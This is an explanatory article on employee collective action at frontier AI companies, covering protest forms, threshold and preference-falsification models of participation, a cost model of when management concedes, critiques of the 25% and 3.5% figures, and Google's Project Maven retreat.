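# Employee collective action inside frontier AI companies

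## What employee collective action is, and why AI companies are an unusual setting

Employee collective action is joint action by two or more employees to change what their employer or a government does. It includes the familiar strikes and unions, as well as internal petitions and open letters. Staff at frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, have used most of these forms since 2018. The main frontier companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google with its research arm Google DeepMind (Gemini), and Meta. Their employees have objected to military contracts, a censored search engine for China, their executives' political spending and, lately, the speed of AI development.

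Results have varied a great deal. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract, two months after some 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Six years later it fired staff who held sit-ins at its offices over a different contract. People inside and outside these companies therefore keep asking what share of staff has to act visibly before a company changes course, and whether a fixed share exists.

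### Collective action and its neighbours

Two people are enough for collective action. US labour law uses the same number for "concerted activity", its term for joint action over working conditions, which it protects from retaliation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, says the law would apply to just two employees standing behind a sign for an "OpenAI Safety Union". Collective action can also be aimed at someone other than the employer. In July 2026, staff from several companies urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, as ABC11 reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

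Unlike employees who act collectively, a whistleblower usually acts alone, disclosing information about wrongdoing, and one person with the right document can be enough. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing is most useful where a firm holds information that outsiders lack, and AI companies fit that description well. But a lone whistleblower depends on secrecy, and Astral Codex Ten warns that companies hunt for leakers by counting how often each employee opened the leaked file. People who act together are protected by their numbers, but only if others can see how many are taking part. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may also break no law, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, so staff who object to the release may have no illegality to disclose and little recourse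 except collective action.

Among the individual actions related to collective action, a private complaint to a manager requires the least of an employee and is the easiest to ignore, since nobody else learns of it. A single resignation is usually just as quiet, but it can become collective if colleagues support it. For example, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

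A company's lobbying is the employer's political activity, however many staff work on it. The additional $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to give to a pro-AI political group would have been an executive's political spending. OpenAI researchers took collective action when they openly criticized that group, as *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes.

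### The forms, from cheap to costly

The table runs roughly in order of what each form costs the person who takes part.

| Form | What the participant does | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal petition | Signs a demand that circulates only inside the company | Managers know the name |
| Anonymous signature | Backs a public letter whose organisers check identities but publish only a count | Exposure, if the list leaks |
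| Named open letter | Signs in public | Standing with managers, and perhaps later jobs |
| Walkout | Stops work for some hours or a day | Pay for the day, and colleagues and managers see who left |
| Threat to resign | Promises to leave unless management gives way | The job, if management refuses; credibility, if the person then stays |
| Resignation | Leaves | Salary, shares not yet earned, and access to colleagues and information |
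| Strike | Stops work until one side gives in | Pay for an unknown period, and possibly the job |
| Union | Joins, votes, pays dues and recruits colleagues over months or years | Time, and retaliation against known organisers |

The table's order does not always hold. Sit-ins are not in the table, but Google fired about 28 people within days of the April 2024 sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The protesters' group puts the eventual total at about 50, and HR NEWS, a newsletter that compared the two figures, found that both still circulate. Unions are at the bottom because they take so long to build, but an employee gives up almost nothing by voting in a secret ballot.

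How much an employee risks by taking part also depends on their circumstances. A sought-after researcher who resigns can have new offers within days. Many US technology workers hold H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay in the country to one employer, and *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the things that keep workers from speaking out. Signing the same letter can therefore be trivial for one employee and reckless for another. Acts that require less sacrifice also attract more people and give management less reason to worry, so it makes little sense to compare 3% of staff signing a letter with 3% of staff quitting.

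### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, distinguished between leaving an organisation one disagrees with, which he called exit, and staying to try to change it, which he called voice. Petitions, letters, walkouts, strikes and unions are all forms of voice. So is a threat to resign, though its force comes from the possibility of leaving.

Hirschman saw that exit and voice can work against each other. If leaving is easy, the people who care most leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Yet if nobody could leave, management would have less reason to listen. Researchers at AI companies can leave more easily than almost any other employees, so both effects should be strong there. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because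 there were too few of them to go around.

Not everyone who resigns in protest thinks it was the best choice. Sofia Liguori helped organise a union drive at DeepMind before resigning in October 2026 over the company's military work, and she later told an interviewer that the staff should have gone on strike that year. Astral Codex Ten describes safety-minded staff elsewhere arguing over whether to quit in protest or stay and organise.

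### Frontier AI companies as employers

Four things set these companies apart from most workplaces, and only the scarcity of researchers clearly favours dissent.

Few people can do the core research at AI companies. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2020 that activism in AI had succeeded because of a coherent shared culture and because demand for AI specialists far outran supply. Together these gave the specialists bargaining power, the ability to make a dispute damaging to the other side while withstanding the damage to themselves. He relied on a handful of prominent cases and could not count the times scarce researchers objected and got nowhere, but pay has since moved as his argument would predict. He cited salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience; Curi puts the 2025 packages of the most elite researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars.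 Steinhorn writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that DeepMind worries so much about staff leaving that it has not made layoffs in years. AI companies' products also need constant upkeep, so management cannot simply wait out a dispute.

This leverage, the loss that a group of employees can credibly impose on the employer, varies widely between groups. A dozen leading researchers who threaten to walk out can probably get a meeting that several hundred salespeople could not. The leverage may not last, either. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems able to do AI research could begin to make the researchers obsolete within a year or so, and DeepMind employees gave Steinhorn a similar reason for organising now.

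Much of the pay comes as company shares, which typically vest in instalments, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Shares also give staff a personal stake in the company's valuation, which makes it awkward to campaign for, say, slower development. But employees who already own valuable shares and can sell them do not need the next pay cheque. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that top researchers have won, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should in time let more of its staff sell their shares. Zvi noted in *AI #195*, a newsletter issue from the day of the listing, that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Shares probably discourage dissent until they vest and make it easier afterwards, though nobody seems to have measured this.

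Many staff joined for a stated mission, usually some version of making advanced AI safe and good for humanity. "Its mission has been central to our lives," wrote the three fired OpenAI researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies. The mission gives such people a standard for judging their employer. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that executives fear their staff deciding they work for the bad guys, because that would hurt recruitment as well as retention. But a mission also leads staff to trust whoever leads it. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic staff follow their chief executive, Dario Amodei, with something close to blind faith. That is a rival's opinion, and Coxon's supporters are evidence against it, but it is plausible that people who believe their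 company is the world's best hope will hesitate to embarrass it.

Information about risk is mostly held inside the company. The California report found that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is what developers choose to disclose. Staff can therefore speak with an authority that outside critics lack, but confidentiality duties often prevent them from publishing the evidence that would persuade others. OpenAI said that it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for breaking rules on sensitive information. They deny it, and Balesni says a company representative told him that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whichever account is right, the knowledge that made them credible also gave the company a reason to dismiss them. Contracts can also forbid employees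 to criticise the company. DeepMind's agreement for researchers contained such a non-disparagement clause, which applied for life. After Liguori published it, the company began considering amending it.

### Why unions are rare in computing jobs

Hardly any employees with this much leverage have unions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Union Members — 2025* (2026), estimated that 239,000 of the 6.5 million workers in computer and mathematical occupations were union members in 2025, a rate of 3.7%, compared with 10.0% for all workers and 5.9% for the private sector. The computing figure includes government employees, who join unions far more often than private-sector staff, so the rate inside private technology companies may well be lower. In professional and technical services, an industry category that covers many computing firms, the rate was 1.3%. These are survey estimates, and October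 data are missing because of a government shutdown, but the gap is too wide for that to affect the comparison.

Pay is part of the explanation. Among full-time workers across the economy, the median union member earned $1,404 a week and the median non-union worker $1,174. In computing, union members earned less than non-members, $1,665 against $2,045. The bureau cautions that such comparisons ignore differences in job, region and firm size, so they don't show that unions lower programmers' wages. Still, a well-paid engineer with stock options sees no obvious pay rise from joining a union. Steinhorn traces the practice of paying technology staff partly in stock to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s.

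Sum and colleagues, who interviewed 44 US technology workers and union staff involved in organising, also describe legal and cultural obstacles. American unions generally win recognition one company at a time, through a majority vote supervised by a federal agency, and this process works badly in an industry full of contractors and subcontractors. People in Silicon Valley also learn from its ideal of the self-made innovator to see success as a personal achievement, and companies retaliate against organising. Three of the four researchers had themselves worked on union campaigns, and they recruited people who were already organising, so the study is better evidence of the obstacles than of how many workers want a union. The first US technology union to win recognition through a federal vote did so only in 2019, and it represented subcontracted Google workers. The Alphabet Workers Union, which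 is open to Google's own staff, is a minority union. Its members pay dues, but it cannot negotiate a collective agreement.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI researchers in the United States will seek formal union recognition, since a few people whom the company cannot replace may get a meeting with the company without it. In Britain, union access rules took effect on 30 October 2026. One result is a deal that lets the union Prospect address Google's UK staff in their offices, as reported in ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*.

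### Main episodes, 2018 to December 2026

- April 2018: About 3,000 Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract; in June Google says it will not renew.
- August 2018: Google staff circulate a letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.
- November 2018: Some 20,000 Google employees and contractors walk out over sexual harassment, by Belfield's account.
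- January 2021: Google workers launch the Alphabet Workers Union.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses chief executive Sam Altman; most of the staff threaten to leave, and he returns within days.
- April 2024: Google fires employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus.
- June 2024: Current and former AI company employees publish "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".
- September 2024: More than 100 current and former AI company employees support SB 1047, a California safety bill; the governor vetoes it.
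- February 2026: Google and OpenAI staff sign open letters during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.
- 5 May 2026: DeepMind's UK staff request recognition of two unions, as Alliance News reported in *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).
- 20 May 2026: DeepMind declines and offers mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).
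- 28 July 2026: About a thousand AI company workers back the Pacing the Frontier petition, as Washenko reported in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026).
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Brockman drops his planned $25 million donation.
- 1 October 2026: OpenAI announces the firing of Korbak, Wang and Balesni.
- October 2026: Liguori resigns from DeepMind.
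- 12 November 2026: The two unions ask Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on union recognition, for a ballot at DeepMind.
- 1 December 2026: Steinhorn reports that the DeepMind vote is near.

### What the question contains

"What share of staff must act visibly before a company changes course?" packs several measurements into one sentence.

A share of staff is the number of current employees who act, divided by a stated group of employees. Counts of participants can include people who are not current employees, such as the contractors in the 2018 walkout and the former employees who signed the right-to-warn letter. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, but they don't give a group to divide that number by. If most of the signers were researchers, the share of all staff who signed would be much smaller than the share of researchers.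 The size of the group can be uncertain even in a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) gives the group as roughly 1,000 people, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. Five hundred votes for the union would be half of the first figure and about 42% of the second.

Visible action is an act that colleagues, managers or the public can observe and count, whether or not they learn the person's name. An anonymous signature qualifies because the total number of signatures is public, but a complaint made in a manager's office does not. An action can also become more visible later. A protest on OpenAI's internal messaging system was visible only to colleagues until the news story *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on the messages.

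A change of course is a decision that the company would not otherwise have made, judged by what the company does and how long the change lasts. Employees' influence is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the protest. Lovely's title credits employees with Brockman's retreat. OpenAI staff also told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting AI regulation towards backing bills in Illinois and California, but a company spokesperson attributed its policy positions to how fast its own technology was advancing. Curi adds that executives across the industry were already adapting to a political backlash. All of these accounts could be partly true. How long a change lasts is easier to check, though it takes time. Brockman's cancelled donation counts as a change of course only if the money does not reach the same cause later by another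 route.

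## When a person joins and when a company gives way

The question "What share of staff does it take?" has two answers because it covers two decisions. Each employee decides whether to act, looking first at colleagues, and management decides whether to give in, looking at the consequences of refusing. There would still be two answers even if an organiser could count every participant in a protest and prove that management would have acted differently without it.

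Whether an employee joins a protest depends on their participation threshold, the number or share of others they must see acting, or expect to act, before they act too. Whether management gives way depends on its concession threshold, the point at which ignoring staff harms the company more than giving them what they ask for. A protest can pass many employees' participation thresholds without reaching management's concession threshold.

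### How one signature leads to another

The standard model of participation comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). It covers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. For example, the police are more likely to catch a rioter in a small crowd than in a large one. Some people will riot alone, some will wait for a crowd, and some will never join. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group they would have to see join before they joined too.

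A low threshold does not necessarily mean strong conviction, because signing is much riskier for some employees than for others. Granovetter made the same point about strikes, arguing that teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign an internal petition that all of them can see. Ana's threshold is 0, so she will sign even if no one else has. Ben's is 1, Chloe's is 2, and so on up to the last employee, whose threshold is 99. Ana signs first. Ben signs after seeing her name, Chloe signs after seeing two names, and the rest follow in order of threshold until all 100 have signed.

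If Ben were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, and everyone else stayed the same, the petition would end with one signature. Ana would sign, but Ben and Chloe would each need two names and see only one, and everyone else would need more than two.

The average threshold in the two workforces differs by a hundredth of a point, too little for any opinion survey to detect, yet management faces a unanimous revolt in one and a lone complainer in the other. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting his riots as the work of a crowd of radicals in one case and a deranged troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. He concluded that nobody should infer what people want from how many turned out. An employer could also stop a petition without changing anyone's mind about its subject, because firing Ana or frightening Ben would be enough.

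The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of staff whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have signed by round t. In the next round everyone whose threshold r(t) satisfies will have signed, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If F(r) is the share of staff who would sign after seeing a share r sign, signing stops when F(r) = r, because the next round adds nobody. Suppose 2% of staff would sign unprompted, seeing 2% sign would bring the total to 5%, and seeing 5% sign would move nobody else. The petition ends at 5%, even if half the company would have joined at 10%.

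Granovetter found that the fragility doesn't depend on the neat ladder of thresholds from 0 to 99. He gave his 100 people bell-shaped thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the number who joined rose gradually to about six. Just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100. He also considered groups of 100 formed at random from a large population in which 1% of people hold each threshold from 0% to 99%. In 37% of such groups nobody has a threshold of zero, so nothing starts. In another 14% one person starts and nobody follows. More than half of the groups therefore produce one protester or none, even though the population's thresholds would allow everyone to join. If a petition spreads at one AI company and stalls at another, that is weak evidence that the two sets of staff disagree.

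People also pay more attention to colleagues they know. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50% stays out when 48 people in a group of 100 have joined. But if the person has 20 friends in the group, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, the 48 joiners count as 63 out of a weighted total of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Staff at AI companies work in teams, so a letter can look nearly unanimous to one team while most of the company doesn't know about it.

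In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, which real people do not. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a little randomness: people usually followed their thresholds but sometimes acted early, held back or dropped out, with an average error rate of about 3%. This made the group's behavior more predictable. In simulated groups of 100 near Granovetter's critical point, exact thresholds led to nearly full participation in a quarter of groups and failure in the rest. With the added randomness, participation spread to the whole group within about 25 rounds, because people who acted early filled gaps that would otherwise have stopped the spread.

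In the simulation, groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable because they offered fewer chances for someone to join on a lucky impulse. Macy and Evtushenko advise organisers of small groups to make sure that the instigators turn up, and organisers of large ones to build enthusiasm and wait. The advice is sensible for an internal petition but transfers less well to riskier acts, because people in the simulation could step back without penalty. An employee who resigns on impulse usually can't, and a named signature remains on the internet.

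Their article also raises the question of whether people want a certain number of others to join them or a certain proportion, which varies from person to person. For someone who fears that managers will single out the signers, 50 names may give enough cover at a company of any size. Someone who fears colleagues' disapproval will care how many of them have not signed. Fifty names are 6% of an 800-person company and 0.6% of an 8,000-person one. As AI companies grow, employees who want a certain number will therefore act at ever smaller percentages.

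*Threshold Model of Collective Behavior*, a reference entry from You On AI, describes a 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus* that gives each person an upper threshold as well, at which they abandon a behaviour because too many of their contacts have taken it up. The entry applies this to fashions in technology. Protest might work similarly if leading researchers lose interest in a letter once signing it no longer marks them out as experts, but that is a guess.

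Granovetter's article contained no empirical test of this theory, and it is hard to observe people's thresholds before they act. Inferring them afterwards is too easy, because somebody can find a set of thresholds that would have produced any successful petition. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complained that commentators on the Arab Spring had done something like this, and that they had lost much of Granovetter's argument in applying it to Cairo. The model is good at showing that opinion alone doesn't determine turnout, but it cannot forecast turnout at a particular company.

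### Why organisers collect names in secret and publish them together

Thresholds depend on what people see others do, and people hide much of what they think. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Under social or material pressure, people publicly state views that differ from the ones they hold privately. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his country as an island of stability.

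In his model, each person weighs the reward or punishment for taking a public position against the discomfort of lying about what they think. Rewards grow and punishments shrink as more people share the position. While few people openly oppose the government, the rewards of loyalty outweigh the discomfort, so even people who loathe the government publicly support it, and everyone who does so makes the opposition look weaker to the rest.

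Kuran worked through several invented societies. In one, a fifth of the public privately want complete change but nobody says so, and the silence sustains itself. If people came to expect more than 15% to oppose the government openly, though, opposition would spread to everyone. In another, the tipping point is 50% and opposition settles at 80%. In a third, no level of expected opposition would start it spreading. These examples illustrate the theory and are not based on measurements. They are still evidence against a fixed tipping point, because the same model produces different tipping points, or none, depending on what people privately want and what they gain or lose by saying it.

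When nobody objects at an AI company's staff meeting, neither management nor the employees can tell from the meeting whether people are content or whether an anonymous survey could reveal enough discontent to set off a revolt. Employees may also hide their doubts about a protest. Once most colleagues have signed a letter, refusing to sign is conspicuous, so a nearly unanimous list may overstate agreement. This caution applies to the letter that most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023.

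Learning that others agree may still not be enough. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that people who will act only if others act need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His example is two co-workers separated on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Both hear the invitation, and each wants to accept, but only if the other does. One sees the other look up at the shout but can't tell whether the other has seen him, so he stays on the bus.

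If an organiser emails 50 employees separately to tell each one that the other 49 object to a contract, everyone has the facts, but nobody knows whether the others opened the email or believed it. Posting the 50 names on a page they are all reading removes most of that doubt.

Whether people act also depends on who talks to whom. In Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), four people will each revolt only if at least three of the four do, counting themselves. In one arrangement they form a square, so each knows that their two neighbours are willing but knows nothing about the person opposite. Nobody acts, because nobody can be sure that their neighbours know of enough other willing people. In the other arrangement, three of them all know one another and the fourth knows only one of the three. The three act and the fourth does not. Both arrangements have four links and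 four equally willing people. A tight research team may therefore act sooner than a larger, looser group that cares just as much.

Ben and Chloe each need two other names, and Ana's is one. Each could supply the second for the other, but on an open petition both wait. If the organiser instead collects names privately and promises to publish them only if enough people sign, Ben and Chloe can both sign, since neither will appear without the other. With Ana that makes three, which satisfies the person whose threshold is 3, and the list grows until it holds all 100 names. The same 100 people, with the same opinions, would produce only one signature on an open petition. Chwe reached a related conclusion, that the extreme fragility in Granovetter's model depends on assuming that communication runs in only one direction, so that Ben can watch Ana but cannot come to an arrangement with Chloe.

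In Kuran's terms, publishing all the names at once raises everyone's estimate of the opposition past the range in which a small rise would fade away. In Chwe's terms, it makes the number of signers common knowledge. It also prevents managers from dealing with the first few signers before the rest join.

Secrecy requires signers to trust the organiser, and a leak at 20 names exposes the people secrecy was meant to protect. Organisers tend to approach people they expect to agree, so the final count is weak evidence of what employees who weren't asked think. Publishing only a count protects the signers, but management then can't tell whether the 200 include the people it most needs to keep.

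### What refusing costs the company

Management cares about that difference because it is weighing costs. As a first approximation, a company gives way when

p × V + R > C.

V is what the company would lose if the participants left, and p is the chance that they carry out the threat. R is the harm that refusing would do to the company's standing outside, with the press, potential recruits, customers and regulators. C is the harm from conceding, which encourages the next group with a demand and may also mean a lost contract or a delayed product. The inequality is a way of setting out the problem, not an empirical finding. Executives have to estimate all four quantities, often poorly, and a sincere threat has no effect if they put p near zero.

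An invented lab has 3,000 employees. Conceding to a staff demand would cost it $500 million, and refusing would bring $150 million of outside damage. Every figure in the table is illustrative.

| | Forty leading researchers | Six hundred other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all staff | 1.3% | 20% |
| Loss to the company per departure | $20m | $0.2m |
| V, the loss if all of them leave | $800m | $120m |
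| p, the chance that they do | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| p × V | $400m | $6m |
| p × V + R | $550m | $156m |
| C, the cost of conceding | $500m | $500m |
| Outcome | Management gives way | Management refuses |

The 600 would lose even if management were certain that they would all leave, since $120 million plus $150 million is $270 million, far short of $500 million. The share of staff is not a term in the inequality, so headcount matters only through its effect on V, p and R.

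The number of researchers needed therefore depends on how likely management thinks they are to leave. At p = 0.5, 36 are enough, or 1.2% of staff. At one in four it takes 71, and at one in ten it takes 176, or 5.9%. The size of the demand matters as much. If conceding cost only $100 million, the outside damage alone would exceed it and no threat would be needed. Greg Brockman's planned $25 million donation was a small sum to give up by these standards, though dropping it may have done political damage that the figure leaves out.

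Three of the simplifications in the example favour the researchers. The table gives both groups the same R, though 600 names might attract far more press coverage than 40. The 600 would win if their protest raised the outside cost above $494 million, which is a lot, but a revolt at a company about to go public might do it. The example also values each departure separately. A company can replace one support engineer fairly easily, but losing 600 people in the same month could stop its products working. At p = 0.05, the 600 would need management to value avoiding that collective loss at more than $7 billion. Finally, the example treats p as a property of individuals, but a person is more likely to leave if close colleagues are leaving, so the chance that a threat succeeds depends on the same kind of threshold that determines who signs a letter. Ordinary staff who organise well enough to leave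 or strike together can raise p, as unions try to do.

Management also has options besides giving way or holding out. It could offer each of the 40 researchers $5 million to stay, at a cost of $200 million. If that cut p from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss from departures would fall to $80 million. With the $150 million of outside damage, the total would be $430 million, less than the cost of conceding. The researchers would be richer but wouldn't get the change they wanted. This works only on people who would set aside their objection for money. Jacob Coxon, who pledged to donate his Anthropic shares, would presumably have been hard to keep that way. Managers can also offer part of what staff want, or spend a year hiring replacements so that V is lower next time.

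Kuran's model applies a similar idea to governments. Each person's public view has a weight, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. As weighted support for the opposition grows, the government has to make larger concessions, and a small but influential share of the population can carry out a revolution. Kuran assumed that even the most influential individual has a tiny effect, so people choose sides for the sake of reputation and integrity rather than to change the result. But a leading AI researcher may reasonably believe that their own resignation will make a difference, which is another reason to act early.

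He also noticed that concessions can come too late. In 1978 the Shah abolished his Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers to appease the protesters, but opinion was turning so fast that he could not have met all their demands, and few would have believed him if he had tried. Executives who wait until a petition has spread through the whole company may likewise find that meeting the original demand no longer ends the dispute.

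### Why 25% and 3.5% do not answer the question

People often use two percentages from serious research outside the workplace in place of the missing share, but neither describes an employer making a decision.

The 25% figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which reports an experiment with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both players earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on one name.

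The researchers then introduced confederates, people secretly working for them, who persistently used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the new name did not spread, and by the last round only 6% of the ordinary participants on average were using it. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, it spread to a majority, and in most of them to at least 72%. In one matched pair of groups, the new name spread only in the group that had one more confederate.

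In the ten small groups, the largest minority that failed to change the convention was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point appears to lie somewhere in between. Centola and colleagues also modeled players who choose the name that has paid best over recent encounters. For large groups, the model's tipping point was about 24.3% when players remember roughly the last dozen rounds, and lower when their memories are shorter. Earlier theories and field studies had proposed anything from 10% to 40%. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be a universal value, and they note that people outside the laboratory may be attached to existing conventions in ways that money for matching names does not capture.

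Nobody in the experiment had the power to refuse, so the confederates needed only to persuade other players. Those players gained by using the same name as their partners and lost nothing by switching once enough partners had switched. A company that gives up a $500 million contract loses revenue. The confederates also risked nothing by holding out, and no one could fire them.

The study is more useful for understanding participation. In Research Live's *Tip the balance*, Centola applies it to sexism in office culture, which he thinks a few more committed people could overturn. Office sexism is a norm among colleagues, and so is whether people at an AI company usually sign open letters. The comparison is imperfect because an employer who dislikes the letters can punish signers, whereas the experimenters had no stake in what people called a face.

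The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a history of resistance campaigns covering more than a century. The 3.5% rule, which is derived from it, is that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5% of its population at the movement's peak. Robson (2019) wrote in a BBC article, *The '3.5% rule'*, that protests on that scale had never failed to bring about change. The number became popular with campaigners. When Chenoweth reported an exception, Tanner (2021) wrote in *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*, addressed to members of the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, that anyone who had been around for a few months would probably know the figure.

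Chenoweth has since heavily qualified the 3.5% rule. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, a 2020 paper, Chenoweth (2024) says the figure describes a sample of past movements and does not prescribe a target. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 appears to have failed decisively although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful mass movements never reached 3.5%. Momentum, organisation and strategic leadership probably matter as much as size, and often come before it. In a passage that the Commons Library reproduces, Chenoweth describes the people in the streets as the tip of an iceberg, with much broader support behind them that only opinion polls could measure. Turning out 3.5% without that support would not reproduce what made past movements succeed.

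Others question the data. Alexei Anisin, whose criticism appears in *3.5% rule* on Kris Yotam's wiki, argues that the dataset leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and overlooks unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, in movements that succeeded. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the dataset. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) pointed out that the work depends on trusting accounts of very different movements, from different times and in different languages, and that the campaigns studied had "maximalist" aims, meaning they sought to replace whole regimes.

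That last point matters most for employees, who rarely want to replace the company. They want it to drop a contract or delay a model. Their position is weaker than that of citizens in that a company can dismiss 3.5% of its staff, and sometimes does so for reasons unrelated to protest, whereas a government cannot dismiss its population. But some researchers have an advantage that few citizens have, which is that they are individually hard to replace.

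In the invented lab, 3.5% of staff is 105 people and 25% is 750. If they come from outside the research group, and the same losses and 5% chance of leaving apply, refusing would cost management about $151 million in total with 105 people and $157.5 million with 750. Conceding would cost $500 million, so management would refuse both groups. It would concede to the 40 researchers, who make up 1.3% of staff.

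## What counts as changing course: Google and Project Maven

Real companies' responses are harder to judge than those of the invented lab, which clearly either concedes or refuses. Google's retreat from Project Maven in June 2018 has become the usual example of a successful staff protest. But the Pentagon continued the project without Google, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise about AI weapons that it had also made in June 2018.

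### What staff asked for and what Google announced

The US military had 1,100 drones and a vast amount of footage for its analysts to interpret. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, its first major effort to have technology companies supply AI for this work. The software would label vehicles, buildings and other objects in the video to help the military choose targets in its bombing campaign against the Islamic State group. According to The Intercept (2018), Google won an 18-month contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it by working through another company, ECS Federal.

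Word of Project Maven spread inside Google in late February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it in March. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees who were not reassured wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which appears in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They asked Google to cancel the project immediately and to write, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They argued that once the military had the software, it could easily use it for the tasks Greene had ruled out. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, a reason that even managers with no objection to military work could accept.

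The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported it on 4 April. In mid-May Gizmodo (2018) put the total at nearly 4,000, and at the start of June Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) gave more than 4,600. The counts rise over time, so they probably describe one growing list, though the last comes from a single unnamed person. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 70,000 employees according to Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*, so even the highest count is below 7% of staff.

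Reporters disagreed more about how many employees resigned. Gizmodo reported about a dozen, Reuters at least 13, and *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) dozens. The lower figure is safer because Gizmodo interviewed several of the people leaving, and "a dozen" easily turns into "dozens" in retelling. One departing employee told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend joining the company.

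More than 700 employees joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, where they discussed ways to protest. Some planned a public rally in San Francisco in July, to coincide with a Google conference.

Outside academics published an open letter in mid-May through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They asked Google to end the contract, stay out of military technology, keep users' personal data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter opened with more than 90 signatures, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and had more than 700 by 1 June, according to The Intercept. By 25 June it had 1,179, according to ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. Several hundred academics therefore signed after Google had announced its decision,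 and only the earlier signatures could have influenced it.

Greene told her staff on Friday 1 June that Google would not renew the contract but would keep working on it until it expired in March 2019. Associated Press (2018) gave the expiry as the end of 2019, but that must be a mistake. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) gives March 2019, which is 18 months after September 2017.

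On 7 June Pichai published Google's AI principles, which ruled out developing AI for weapons, for other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

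### Statement, decision and lasting rule

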